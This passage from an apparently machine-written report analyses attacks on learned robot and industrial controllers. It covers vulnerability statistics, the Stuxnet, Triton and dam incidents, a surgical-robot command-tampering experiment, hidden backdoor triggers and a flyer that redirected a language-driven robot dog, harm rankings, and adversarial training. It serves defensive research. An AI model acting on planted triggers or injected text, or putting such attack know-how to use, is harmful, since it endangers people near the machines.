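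The 2026 flaw most relevant to learned controllers was in LeRobot, an open-source platform from the AI company Hugging Face. OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) places it in the PolicyServer, the component that runs a learned policy and sends its commands to the robot. An attacker could run code there without logging in, and could presumably send the robot any commands in place of the policy's. No patch existed when the OECD recorded the flaw in April.

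### What the robot vulnerability database counts

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of security flaws in robots, drones and related AI software on 2 December 2026. Its first analysis uses data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives these results:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
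| Robot records: attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: judged capable of serious physical effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Fewer than a quarter of the assessed records are specific to robots, so the 79% figure mostly reflects other systems. The 65.5% figure is more useful for judging a robot, and it matches the pattern in the Unitree and Universal Robots cases. Only eight of the 1,134 weaknesses required an attacker to touch the hardware, so physical barriers protect against very few of them.

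These are shares of known weaknesses, so they don't give the chance that a particular robot is vulnerable. The database contains publicly disclosed flaws, and Modern Robotics & A.I. gives no rule for how the group selected or assessed them. Researchers can only examine machines they can get hold of, and they probably prefer to report flaws that work from a distance. Both would raise the share of remote attacks. A robot with no entries may be secure or may never have been examined.

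The most alarming flaws are those that a stranger can use over a network to cause serious physical harm. A buyer would most like to know how many there are, but the published totals do not show this. The number could be anything from none to all 81 of the physically dangerous flaws. The figure for fixes also needs care, because a flaw without a confirmed fix may have an unconfirmed one. This was the case for the G1 after Unitree released firmware that Laflamme had not checked.

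The security firm VicOne helped to build the database, and the group's profile on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, names the researchers behind a VicOne laboratory as the organisers. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* nevertheless calls the group "vendor-neutral". VicOne sells robot security, so it benefits if robots look insecure. This matters most for the 81 flaws classed as physically dangerous, because the group classed them by its own judgement and not from demonstrated attacks.

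### Sabotage of industrial equipment

The best-known case of sabotage through altered commands is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and was discovered in 2010. It spread through infected USB drives and flaws in Windows until it reached the industrial controllers. The control-security specialist Ralph Langner described two versions in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). One closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying a 21-second loop of recorded normal readings. The other occasionally changed the speed of the rotors.

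Langner argued that the Stuxnet attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out instead, so that the failures would look like poor engineering. Researchers who study stealthy attacks consider this kind of attacker. The attackers limited the damage they did at any one time and hid the dangerous quantity from the operators, as the attack on the water tanks did. They did this using detailed knowledge of the plant, which had no learned controller to attack.

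In 2017 attackers installed malicious software, now known as Triton, on the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This system was separate from the plant's other controls and was meant to shut the process down if it became dangerous. The attackers reached it through the plant's computers, and their software could reprogram it. Someone had left the physical key on the safety controllers in the position that permits reprogramming. The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. If it had worked, operators might have kept running the plant after its last protection had stopped functioning.

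A more recent attack needed far less skill. In April 2025 someone took remote control of a dam at Bremanger in western Norway and opened a valve, which released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. The intruder changed one command to one actuator and did not need to hide the change or time it well. Nobody was hurt, and the harm was modest because the valve released much less water than the river could carry. The dam's operator suspected a weak password, and the head of Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

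### A surgical robot whose commands changed after the safety check

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) came closer to the action-space attacks of RL research in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*. They experimented on the RAVEN II, a research robot for remote surgery. The surgeon moves hand controls, and software turns those movements into motor commands and checks those commands against safety limits.

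The researchers assumed that an attacker had already put malicious code on the robot's control computer. Their code altered the motor commands after the software had checked them, so the motors received commands that had not been checked. It also monitored the robot's internal messages to detect when the surgeon was operating, and altered commands only then. The altered commands could make the arms jump or halt the robot in the middle of a procedure.

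The RAVEN II had no learned policy, but a machine that had one would have the same weak point. A safety check protects the motors only if nothing can change the command after the check. The experiment also suggests that an attacker can time an attack well with few resources. The look-ahead attack in the previous section needs a copy of the policy and a simulator to find a vulnerable moment, whereas this code only had to detect that surgery was under way.

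### Robots that act on words and pictures

Some newer robots use a language model to plan their actions, and an attacker can influence such a robot without altering its commands. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reported on a test, presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026, in which a hidden trigger redirected a robot arm towards a model of a human hand. A hidden trigger is an input that makes a model behave in a way the attacker has chosen. The robot behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing can easily miss it.

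In a demonstration in Taiwan, researchers at VicOne needed only a paper flyer to change a robot dog's behavior. iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) reports that they had trained the dog to raise its fists at a picture of a boxer and to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman. When they placed a flyer with phrases about combat readiness in large type in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. VicOne sells security and staged the demonstration on a robot it had trained itself, so the result is weak evidence of how often the trick would work elsewhere.

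In both cases, as with a policy corrupted during training, the motors correctly carried out a bad decision, so comparing commands with movements would not have revealed the attack. Most of the RL controllers in this report receive only positions and speeds, so an attacker could not influence them with text on a flyer.

### Why attackers have not needed optimised attacks

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) discusses the gap between research and practice. A gradient describes how a network's output responds to small changes in its input, and many white-box attacks use it to find the most damaging change. The paper examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector based on machine learning. The pages mostly relied on simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

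Attackers reached the machines in this section through missing logins, overly broad permissions, programming errors and probably a weak password. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) likewise predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. An attacker who can steer a robot through its own app gains little from calculating the ideal change to each motor command.

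That could change as the easy routes close. If a manufacturer adds proper logins and strict limits on each command, an attacker who still gets in can do less and has more reason to choose commands carefully. Stuxnet's developers were willing to put a great deal of work into causing limited, hidden damage. AI is also making some of this work easier. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when researchers simply directed them to the code. Such tools also help defenders who fix the bugs they find.

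None of the cases here involved an optimised attack on an RL controller, and there appears to be no public report of one outside research. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. RL controllers are still new in equipment that a saboteur would want to damage. A crash caused by well-timed changes to commands could also be mistaken for an accident, unless the machine had recorded both the commands the policy computed and those the motors received.

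Several such attacks could have happened without any becoming public. Suppose that investigators recognise and publish one attack in ten, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no public case after $n$ attacks is then $0.9^n$, which is 35% after ten attacks and about 5% after 28. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and it may be too high for a careful attacker.

The record is more useful for deciding where to spend money first. A policy trained to withstand small changes to its commands gives little protection if anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi can steer it. Logins, separate keys for each machine and a stop button that doesn't depend on the same network would have blocked or limited many of the takeovers described here, whether or not the controller was learned.

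## Ranking deployments by the harm a manipulated controller could do

Someone responsible for several machines can't protect them all equally well and has to decide where to start. The harm a manipulated controller could do depends partly on whether a person can take over and how many machines share the same flaw. A fighter jet looks far more dangerous than a robot that carries laundry, but a jet on a test flight has a pilot who can take over, and one flaw may affect thousands of identical home robots.

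### Seven questions about a machine

| Factor | Question | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | How much energy, or how dangerous a substance, can commands release? | Limits the damage one machine can do |
| People | How close do people come to it? | Separates injuries from repair bills |
| Time | Can anyone intervene before the harm occurs? | Decides whether an alarm or a stop button is any use |
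| Safe state | Is there a condition in which it can do no further harm, and how quickly can it get there? | Decides what an intervention can achieve |
| Independent protection | Does anything beyond the attacker's reach stand between a command and the harm? | Can reduce a disaster to a shutdown |
| Fleet size | How many identical units does one flaw reach? | Multiplies the harm |
| Access | How hard is it to reach the commands? | Changes how likely an attack is, not how bad |

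The questions about time and safe states belong together because a safe state helps only if there is time to reach it. Suppose a storage tank has 60 cubic metres of spare room and an altered command overfills it by 6 cubic metres a minute. The operators have ten minutes to notice and close a valve, which is plenty. But if an altered command makes a car swerve with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the car moves 1.5 metres in the first second and is partly in the next lane. A driver who takes a second and a half to react is too late to prevent this, even though standing still is a very good safe state for a car.

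Protection is independent only if an attacker who alters the commands can't also alter the protection. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the computer does. A speed limit in the same software as the policy is much weaker, because an intruder who controls the computer may be able to remove it.

Access is best considered separately from the other six factors. It can change quickly when a manufacturer fixes a vulnerability, as Shark did for its vacuums, whereas a machine's weight and surroundings change slowly. It makes sense to rank machines by harm first, then use access to decide which of the dangerous ones is most urgent.

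### The energy comparison

A moving machine carries kinetic energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed. With round numbers:

| Machine | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 35 kg robot | 2 m/s | 70 J |
| 10 kg drone | 15 m/s | about 1,100 J |
| 2,000 kg car | 15 m/s | 225,000 J |
| 10,000 kg fighter jet | 250 m/s | about 310 million J |

The car carries 200 times as much energy as the drone and about 3,200 times as much as the robot, so by energy alone it ranks as the most dangerous of the three.

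An estimate of possible harm should use the highest speed the hardware can reach, because altered commands could push a machine well above its normal speed. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes learned policies that ran Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, at over 5.2 m/s, more than triple the maximum of its default controller. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 35 kg robot at 5.2 m/s carries about 470 J, more than nine times what it would carry at the default maximum.

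Height adds energy too. If a 35 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops 0.7 metres in a fall, the fall releases about 240 J, more than three times the robot's kinetic energy when walking. A 10 kg drone falling from 50 metres would hit the ground with about 4,900 J if there were no air resistance. Cutting the power is therefore a poor emergency stop for either machine if somebody is underneath.

Energy can also be a poor measure of potential harm. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to control a simulated fusion plasma on the scale of ITER, the large experimental reactor under construction in France. The policy's targets for the heat stored in the plasma ranged from 150 to 448.5 million joules, which includes the jet's 310 million. But the jet could harm more people, because it could come down on a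 town, while the plasma would release its heat inside a steel vessel that people keep away from. Energy is no guide at all to the harm from drugs and poisons, since a pump needs hardly any energy to deliver a fatal dose.

### How the order changes

A rough estimate of the number of people seriously hurt in one attack is the product of four numbers: the number of units the attacker reaches, the chance that somebody is in the way of a given unit, the chance that protection fails, and the chance that the impact causes a serious injury. All the probabilities below are invented, and a 1 in the fourth column means there is no protection.

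| Deployment | Units | Person in the way | Protection fails | Serious injury | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a busy street | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The same car with independent emergency braking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The same car on a fenced test track | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Drone over a crowd | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Home robot | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
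| Home robots that share a flaw | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 50 |

The unprotected car ranks only slightly above the drone, despite having 200 times its energy. With independent braking, the car ranks well below the drone, because a car can brake to a safe stop but a drone over a crowd has nowhere safe to stop. Distance has an even larger effect, and on the fenced track the car ranks below a single home robot.

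Fleet size changes the ranking more than any other factor. Fifty home robots could together do as much harm as one car in a busy street, and 10,000 could do far more. Cars also come in fleets, however, and a flaw that reached 10,000 cars in traffic would put them back above the robots. The fleet size to use is smaller than the number of units sold, because it includes only units that are switched on, run the flawed software and are within the attacker's reach.

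Such a table is most useful for finding out which conclusions depend on the guesses. If the robot's injury figure is ten times too high, 10,000 robots still cause 5 expected injuries, twenty times as many as the car. A small change in any estimate could reverse the order of the unprotected car and the drone, so the two are effectively tied. A one-in-ten failure rate for braking may be right for accidental faults, but an attacker who can also reach the braking computer can make it fail every time.

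### Small drones and combat aircraft

RL controls small drones mainly in research and racing, including the April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi. Altered commands could make a drone fly into people or fall on them. Keeping drones away from people is the best protection, since a drone over an empty field can do little harm. A separate device that forces a landing also helps if the ground below is clear.

RL is being tested in combat aircraft. Helsing (2025), a European defence company, announced that its AI agent Centaur had controlled a Saab Gripen E fighter in flights over the Baltic Sea. It said Centaur builds on RL in which the agent practises against copies of itself. Centaur manoeuvred against another Gripen and gave the pilot fire commands. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, a safety pilot was on board to take over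 if needed.

American trials are more extensive, but it is unclear from public accounts how the agents were trained. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 autonomous interceptions of airborne targets in eight flights of a modified test jet. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, describes an F-16 that an AI agent flies while a pilot monitors it from the cockpit. DARPA's programme is called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, but the name is not evidence that the agent was trained by reinforcement learning.

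The F-16's pilot can return to human control with a switch. How well the switch protects against altered commands depends on its wiring. An attacker on the AI computer loses control at once if the switch physically disconnects the AI's commands, but may be able to ignore a switch that only signals that computer to stop. The pilot may also have little time to react, because a jet diving vertically at 250 m/s from 1,000 metres hits the ground in four seconds. The pilot's presence still makes these trials considerably safer than flying the same agent in an uncrewed aircraft, one of the uses DARPA envisions.

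### Legged and humanoid robots

Robot dogs that use RL to walk are in regular use. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company built RL into Spot's walking control, and reports that Spot robots at customers' sites have walked more than 250,000 km in total. These robots inspect factories and work in nuclear plants being dismantled. Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* adds that the robot combines RL with model predictive control, a conventional method that plans movements a short way ahead. The learned part is therefore only one place where an attacker could alter a command.

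Humanoid robots are spreading faster, though estimates of how fast differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026. One research firm counted about 19,100 robots shipped worldwide and another more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. None of these figures shows how many of the robots walk with a learned policy.

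One manufacturer's figures matter more for fleet size, because robots of the same model or with the same software usually share a flaw. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Unitree had made more than 11,000 of its G1 model by June. If all of them walked at 2 m/s at once, their combined kinetic energy would be about 770,000 J, the same as three or four cars. This total understates the danger, because the energy would be spread over 11,000 places, and there may be someone in each.

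A manipulated humanoid could walk into someone, fall on a child or close its hand on a finger. Crushing injuries depend more on the force of the joints than on the robot's speed. Most attacks would probably cause bruises, but a robot at the top of a staircase could cause worse injuries. A stop button on a separate circuit helps a lot with a four-legged robot, which can sink to the floor. A humanoid that loses power while standing falls over, so its emergency stop should make it kneel or sit first, which requires working commands.

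Humanoids also rank high on access, because the flaws in Unitree's G1 opened many of them to strangers.

### Road vehicles

It is unclear whether RL controls any car on sale. Researchers have tried learned policies on real cars, but manufacturers rarely disclose which training method produced the part that steers and brakes. Many systems also mix several methods. A buyer who needs to know has to ask the maker which component computes the final command.

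Altered commands could do serious harm in a car because it is heavy, travels close to people and shares its software with thousands of other cars. Braking can counter sudden acceleration but may come too late after a sudden swerve, so altered steering is worse in this respect. If the steering wheel is mechanically linked to the tyres, a driver can resist the steering motor as long as the motor's strength is limited. Cars without that link, or without a driver, need a separate computer that can slow the car and keep it in its lane.

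Attackers may also be able to cause harm without access to the command path. Li and colleagues note that a small change to a camera's input may cause an autonomous vehicle to misread a stop sign. A device that guards only the commands would not prevent this.

### Process plants

Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several RL agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In this process, a liquid called amine absorbs unwanted gases, usually carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, and steam then drives them off so that the plant can reuse the liquid. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, though Yokogawa was still evaluating the system.

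Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous and flammable. Altered commands could leave too much of it in the product or upset pressures and temperatures in the equipment, and a leak could hurt many people at once. But conditions in a large plant's tanks and columns usually take minutes to drift out of range, so operators have time to switch to manual control. Relief valves and gas detectors can also act without the controller.

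Outsiders can't easily judge how much independent protection Fadhili has. Yokogawa reports that it connected the agents to the plant's production control system to use the existing safety functions. That is reassuring about accidents, but for attacks it matters whether those functions run on separate equipment that the control system can't reprogram, and Yokogawa's announcement doesn't specify this. Even separate equipment needs protection, as the Triton attack showed.

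Yokogawa also says such agents can cope, to some extent, with situations they haven't met before. This ability, like a drone's ability to cope with wind, gives little assurance that they would withstand a deliberate attack.

### Power grids and building energy

In energy systems, RL control has mostly stayed in simulation. Broda-Milian (2024), in *The ART of CityLearn*, attacked simulated policies that decide when a building's battery charges and discharges. The attacks altered the policies' observations and significantly affected the buildings' energy use, and small alterations were difficult to detect. Some types of policy were far more robust than others, so a building owner gains some protection by choosing a more robust type.

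A single hijacked battery might raise a household's electricity bill or, if its own protective electronics also failed, start a fire. The danger to the grid comes from hijacking many batteries at once. If an attacker switched 100,000 home batteries from discharging at 5 kilowatts to charging at 5 kilowatts, demand on the grid would rise within seconds by 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. Broda-Milian's policies made one decision an hour, but an attacker who alters commands directly does not have to keep to that schedule.

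Grids have independent protection against such a jump. When the supply frequency falls, relays automatically disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest. This turns a possible collapse into a local blackout, which is still dangerous for anyone who relies on electrical medical equipment at home. Random delays in each battery, built into separate hardware, would be a cheap further safeguard because the change would reach the grid gradually.

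### Medical devices

RL doesn't appear to control any medical device in routine use. Researchers have studied it for insulin dosing, largely in simulation. The automated insulin pumps on sale generally use conventional control methods.

If a policy ran an insulin pump, almost every factor except energy would increase the harm it could do. The patient is always connected, and the reservoir may hold several days' supply. A hard limit on the dose per hour, in a circuit the policy can't change, would prevent the worst outcome.

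Whether a drug pump can be stopped safely depends on the drug. After an insulin pump stops, a patient can usually manage for long enough to respond to an alarm and inject insulin by hand. A patient who relies on a hospital pump to maintain blood pressure does not have that time, so an attacker could cause harm just by switching the pump off.

### Fusion experiments

Fusion machines have run learned policies in short trials. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot, electrically charged gas, or plasma, in place. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that commanded 18 magnet coils on an American tokamak every 250 microseconds. The policy could take over in the middle of a run, so the team tested it at the end of experiments to avoid disturbing other people's work. *Reinforcement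 learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a policy that controlled the plasma's height in more than ten runs of a Chinese machine. In seven representative runs, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres.

Routine use in tokamaks is some way off. *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that most machine-learning tools for tokamaks have been stand-alone demonstrations. Google DeepMind helped to control a Swiss tokamak with RL and has since begun work on SPARC, a machine designed to produce more fusion power than it takes to run (Google DeepMind, 2025).

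Altered commands could wreck expensive equipment. Xing and colleagues warn that a plasma that drifts up or down out of control can put severe loads on the machine and threaten its structure. Instabilities grow within milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene. Shutting the machine down instantly would not make it safe, because ending the plasma abruptly damages it.

Fusion machines already have accidental disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma. In a recent set of 251 runs on EXL-50U, 95 ended in one. An attacker who caused one more would add little to the usual wear, although a deliberate disruption at the highest possible energy could be much worse than a typical one. People stay out of the machine hall during a run, so fusion ranks near the bottom by harm to people, but it would rank much higher by cost.

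In the simulated ITER controller of Choi and colleagues, heating power can change by at most 5 megawatts every half second, so an attacker would need ten seconds to raise it from zero to the full 100 megawatts. This limit helps only if equipment outside the policy's computer enforces it. False measurements remain a problem because a good controller responds to its readings. The researchers checked that the policy would do so by adding an error to the stored-energy reading. If that reading is 50 million joules too low, a policy that tracks its target perfectly will put 50 million joules too much into the plasma.

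### Misuse by the operator

The table below ranks the classes of deployment by the worst plausible harm to people if an outsider altered the commands of a machine with typical protection. The ranking is a judgement and disregards whether RL controls these machines yet. The last column covers misuse by the machine's own operator, which does not affect the ranking.

| Deployment | Is RL in control? | Altered commands | Misuse by the operator |
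|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Deployed at one gas plant | Fire or poisonous leak | Running beyond safe limits to save money |
| Road vehicles | Unclear | Deaths in traffic, possibly in many cars | Driving into a crowd |
| Combat aircraft | On trial | Crash on people below | Unlawful attack |
| Power grids and buildings | Simulated | Blackout, if many units act together | Manipulating prices or cutting off customers |
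| Medical devices | Mainly simulated | Death of a patient | Deliberate overdose |
| Legged and humanoid robots | Deployed | Mostly minor injuries, possibly in thousands of places | Intimidation, spying or carrying a weapon |
| Small drones | Research and racing | Injury to someone below | Carrying explosives |
| Fusion experiments | On trial | Costly damage | Little obvious use |

Ranking the deployments by the severity of the last column would give a different order. A small drone ranks near the bottom for harm from altered commands, but a kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, nearly 4,000 times the kinetic energy of a 10 kg drone in flight. The harm an armed drone could do depends heavily on the skill its policy has learned, such as chasing a moving target, and very little on the drone's speed.

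Protecting the command path does not prevent this kind of misuse, and may even help an operator with bad intentions keep control of the machine. The safeguards that can work are decisions about who may buy the machine, what it may carry and who must approve an attack. In the Gripen flights, Centaur gave its fire commands to a pilot, so the policy did not control the weapon directly. This also gives some protection against an outsider, if the pilot can check the target independently.

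An employee who sabotages a plant falls between the two columns, because the employee has legitimate access but acts against the owner. The owner can guard against this, for example by requiring a second person to approve changes to the safety settings. Such rules give very little protection when the owner is the one misusing the machine.

### Does physical action make an attack worse?

In their 2020 paper on steering machines to a chosen place, Lee and colleagues expect the effects of such attacks to be "especially high" where an RL algorithm's decisions become physical actions. They make this claim in the broader-impact statement, which discusses possible effects on society. Their experiments can't confirm it, because they included no comparison with an attack on a system that only handles data.

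A company can reverse a fraudulent payment or restore a file from a backup, but it can't undo a death. Physical harm can also happen faster than people can react. These points support a modest version of the claim, that altering physical commands makes severe and permanent harm possible.

Whether a controller acts physically is not a reliable guide to how much harm it could do if manipulated. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do very little, while a manipulated trading program could ruin thousands of people without moving anything. The intruder at the Norwegian dam altered a physical command and hurt no one.

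The harm a manipulated controller could do depends less on whether its output is physical than on what the output directs and which safeguards are in place. Traffic lights, one of the uses of RL that Lee and colleagues mention, are hard to classify as physical or non-physical control. A signal only switches lamps, yet it directs vehicles with far more energy than a robot. Many signal cabinets contain a separate device that sets the lights flashing if conflicting directions turn green together. With that device, an attacker can still cause long queues but should have trouble causing crashes through conflicting green lights.

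### Why experts would order the list differently

A security specialist might rank deployments by how easily outsiders can gain access, and put humanoid robots first because outsiders have repeatedly done so. That ranking is reasonable for deciding what to fix this month. It is less suitable for deciding whether to install a learned controller in a chemical plant, where a rare attack could kill many people.

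Li and colleagues organise their survey by capability, on the principle that "deeper capability entails broader risk". A machine that only senses has the fewest points of attack. Reasoning, planning, movement, memory and the use of software tools each add more. By that measure, a household robot with a memory and internet access ranks above a gas-plant controller that reads some sensors and sets a few valves. The measure helps estimate how many points of attack a defender has to watch, but it doesn't account for how much harm an attack on each could do.

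Process-safety engineers often estimate how frequently accidents will happen by multiplying probabilities. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, and two independent protections fail one time in ten and one time in a hundred, an accident should occur about once in 10,000 years. This works for accidents because unrelated parts seldom fail together, but an attacker can try to disable both protections before causing the fault, which makes the estimate invalid. An engineer who trusts the plant's protections would rank the deployment much lower, while one who has studied Triton, malware that targeted a petrochemical plant's safety system, might leave it at the top.

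No dataset is sufficient to rank deployments by harm. The robot vulnerability database counts flaws rather than injuries. A fair comparison would need the number of attacks on each class of machine, the hours each class has operated and the harm those attacks caused.

A few years without an attack would also not be enough to estimate the risk. If 10,000 unrelated machines ran for a year without an attack, a standard calculation would put the yearly risk below about 3 in 10,000 per machine, with 95% confidence. But if the machines were robots with the same software and cloud service, one flaw could expose all of them on the same day, so a year without an attack would be closer to a single observation than to 10,000.

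## Training a controller to withstand altered commands

Adversarial training changes the policy itself, whereas logins and separate stop buttons protect it from outside. This training alters the policy's commands while it is still learning, so that it learns to cope with the interference. The finished policy runs on the same hardware at the same speed as one trained without altered commands, which suits machines with little computing power to spare, such as small drones.

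### A game between controller and adversary

In most versions, the attacker in training is a second policy, the adversary, which learns to make the first one fail. Its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Training looks for the policy that does best against its worst adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

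Here $\pi$ is the controller's policy, $\nu$ is the adversary, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. Ordinary training has only the maximum. In practice, training alternates between improving the controller against a fixed adversary and updating the adversary to find new weaknesses in a fixed controller. Training against an adversary that never changed might teach the controller to withstand only one attack.

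The behavior a controller learns depends on how the adversary is allowed to alter its commands. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defined two models that later papers still use for comparison. In both, a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength. In the replacement model, the adversary's command replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In the blending model, the machine always receives the mixture $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha a'$, where $a$ is the policy's command and $a'$ is the adversary's.

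Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1. If the policy commands 0.8 and the adversary commands −1, the motor receives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62. For the motor to receive 0.8, the policy would have to command 1.0, because 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Since 1.0 is the largest command the policy can give, the motor can't receive more than 0.8 while the adversary commands −1.

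Training against such an adversary can therefore teach a policy to command more than the task needs. A policy that receives only the machine's present state can't detect whether anyone altered its last command, so it may command 1.0 even when nobody is attacking and 0.8 would be right. Feedback will correct some of the overshoot, but the machine will fly or walk less well than it could.

In the replacement model, the same motor receives 0.8 nine times out of ten and −1 the rest of the time. The average is again 0.62, but the policy has to deal with occasional violent jerks instead of a steady pull. At 100 steps a second, the adversary controls three steps in a row about once every eleven seconds, and ten in a row, a tenth of a second, about once every three and a half years. This training therefore prepares a policy for isolated bad commands but hardly at all for an intruder who keeps continuous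 control.

Tessler and colleagues proved that their training procedure finds the best policy under the replacement model if it can compute every value exactly. Neural networks only approximate those values, so the guarantee doesn't apply to real controllers. Under the blending model, the best policy may have to choose its commands partly at random.

In simulation, both models beat ordinary training on most tasks, even when nothing interfered with the machine. However, the tests used random commands and changed body weights rather than an attacker who had studied the finished policy, so they are better evidence about accidents than about attacks. On a pole-balancing task, the replacement model did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover every kind of worst-case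 change.

### Pushing the body instead of changing the commands

Two years earlier, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) had considered letting the adversary use the policy's own controls, which they likened to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred an adversary that pushes on chosen points of the simulated body, such as a walker's feet. Such an adversary can aim at known weak points and do things that the robot's own motors can't.

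The adversary learned some clever pushes. For example, when a cart balancing a pole was already moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to stay under the pole and risked running out of track. Pushing the other way would have done less, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. On a two-legged walker with no disturbance, their best policy scored 5,854 and the best ordinary one scored 5,418. Their policies also coped better with unfamiliar weights and friction, and with newly trained adversaries that pushed in the same places.

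Altering a robot's commands is more like using the second set of controls in a dual-control car than like pushing the robot. A push on the foot and a false command to the hip can both topple a robot, but they make it move differently before it falls. Training against pushes probably helps against altered commands to the extent that the movements are alike, but Pinto and colleagues didn't test this.

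Every method of this kind has difficulty setting the adversary's strength. A strong enough adversary can always stop the controller from succeeding, and a controller that always fails learns very little. The controller also learns little from a weak adversary. Much of the later research tries to find a useful strength in between.

The number of adversaries also matters. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) compares training against one adversary with training against a group. Policies trained against one adversary coped fairly well with random noise in their commands, but those trained against a group did better against a new adversary that had learned to exploit the finished policy. The group method worked only when training updated just the most damaging adversaries. When it updated all of them, the policy did badly even against the adversaries it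 had trained with. A defender should care most about the result against the new adversary, because a real attacker can also study a controller after training has ended.

### Training against altered commands

In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained policies on Lunar Lander under the step-by-step attack, which alters each command without planning ahead. The attack computed its changes from the policy's current weights at every step of 15,000 training episodes, with a budget of 1. The researchers measured the size of a change by adding up its parts for seven policies and by straight-line distance for another seven.

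| How the budget measures size | Training | Reward with no attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | Ordinary | 2.21 ± 0.74 | 0.74 ± 1.33 |
| Sum of changes | Adversarial | 2.21 ± 0.54 | 2.39 ± 0.47 |
| Straight-line distance | Ordinary | 2.21 ± 0.74 | 0.60 ± 1.10 |
| Straight-line distance | Adversarial | 1.74 ± 0.63 | 2.00 ± 0.61 |

On this scale, a reward above 2.5 means a clean landing with the engines off. Between 1.0 and 2.5, the lander comes down safely but leaves an engine running, and below 1.0, it crashes or flies out of view. Under attack, the average reward for ordinary policies fell into the crash range, although many of their flights still landed safely with an engine on.

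The adversarially trained policies did better under attack than without it. The differences are small compared with the spread, but both are in the direction the motor example suggests. These policies had never trained without an attack, and they seem to have learned to act as if one were present. With the straight-line budget, this reduced their reward in normal conditions by about a fifth.

Tan and colleagues used the same kind of attack for training and testing. They didn't try the look-ahead attack, which can do more harm with the same total budget, so the good scores may not hold against an attacker who plans ahead.

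Lee and colleagues faced a harder problem in 2020, because their adversary steers a robot to a goal the attacker chooses. They tried three ways of training a policy to resist it. Training an untrained policy and an untrained adversary together produced no resistance, and neither did training an untrained policy against an already skilled adversary. They succeeded by taking a policy that could already do its task and fine-tuning it, meaning training it further, against a skilled adversary.

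The researchers suspect that under strong attacks, an untrained policy has only bad runs to learn from. A policy that can already reach its goal is more likely to succeed occasionally, and it can learn from those successes.

The table gives the number of goals reached per episode, when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart.

| Goals reached per episode | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
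|---|---|---|
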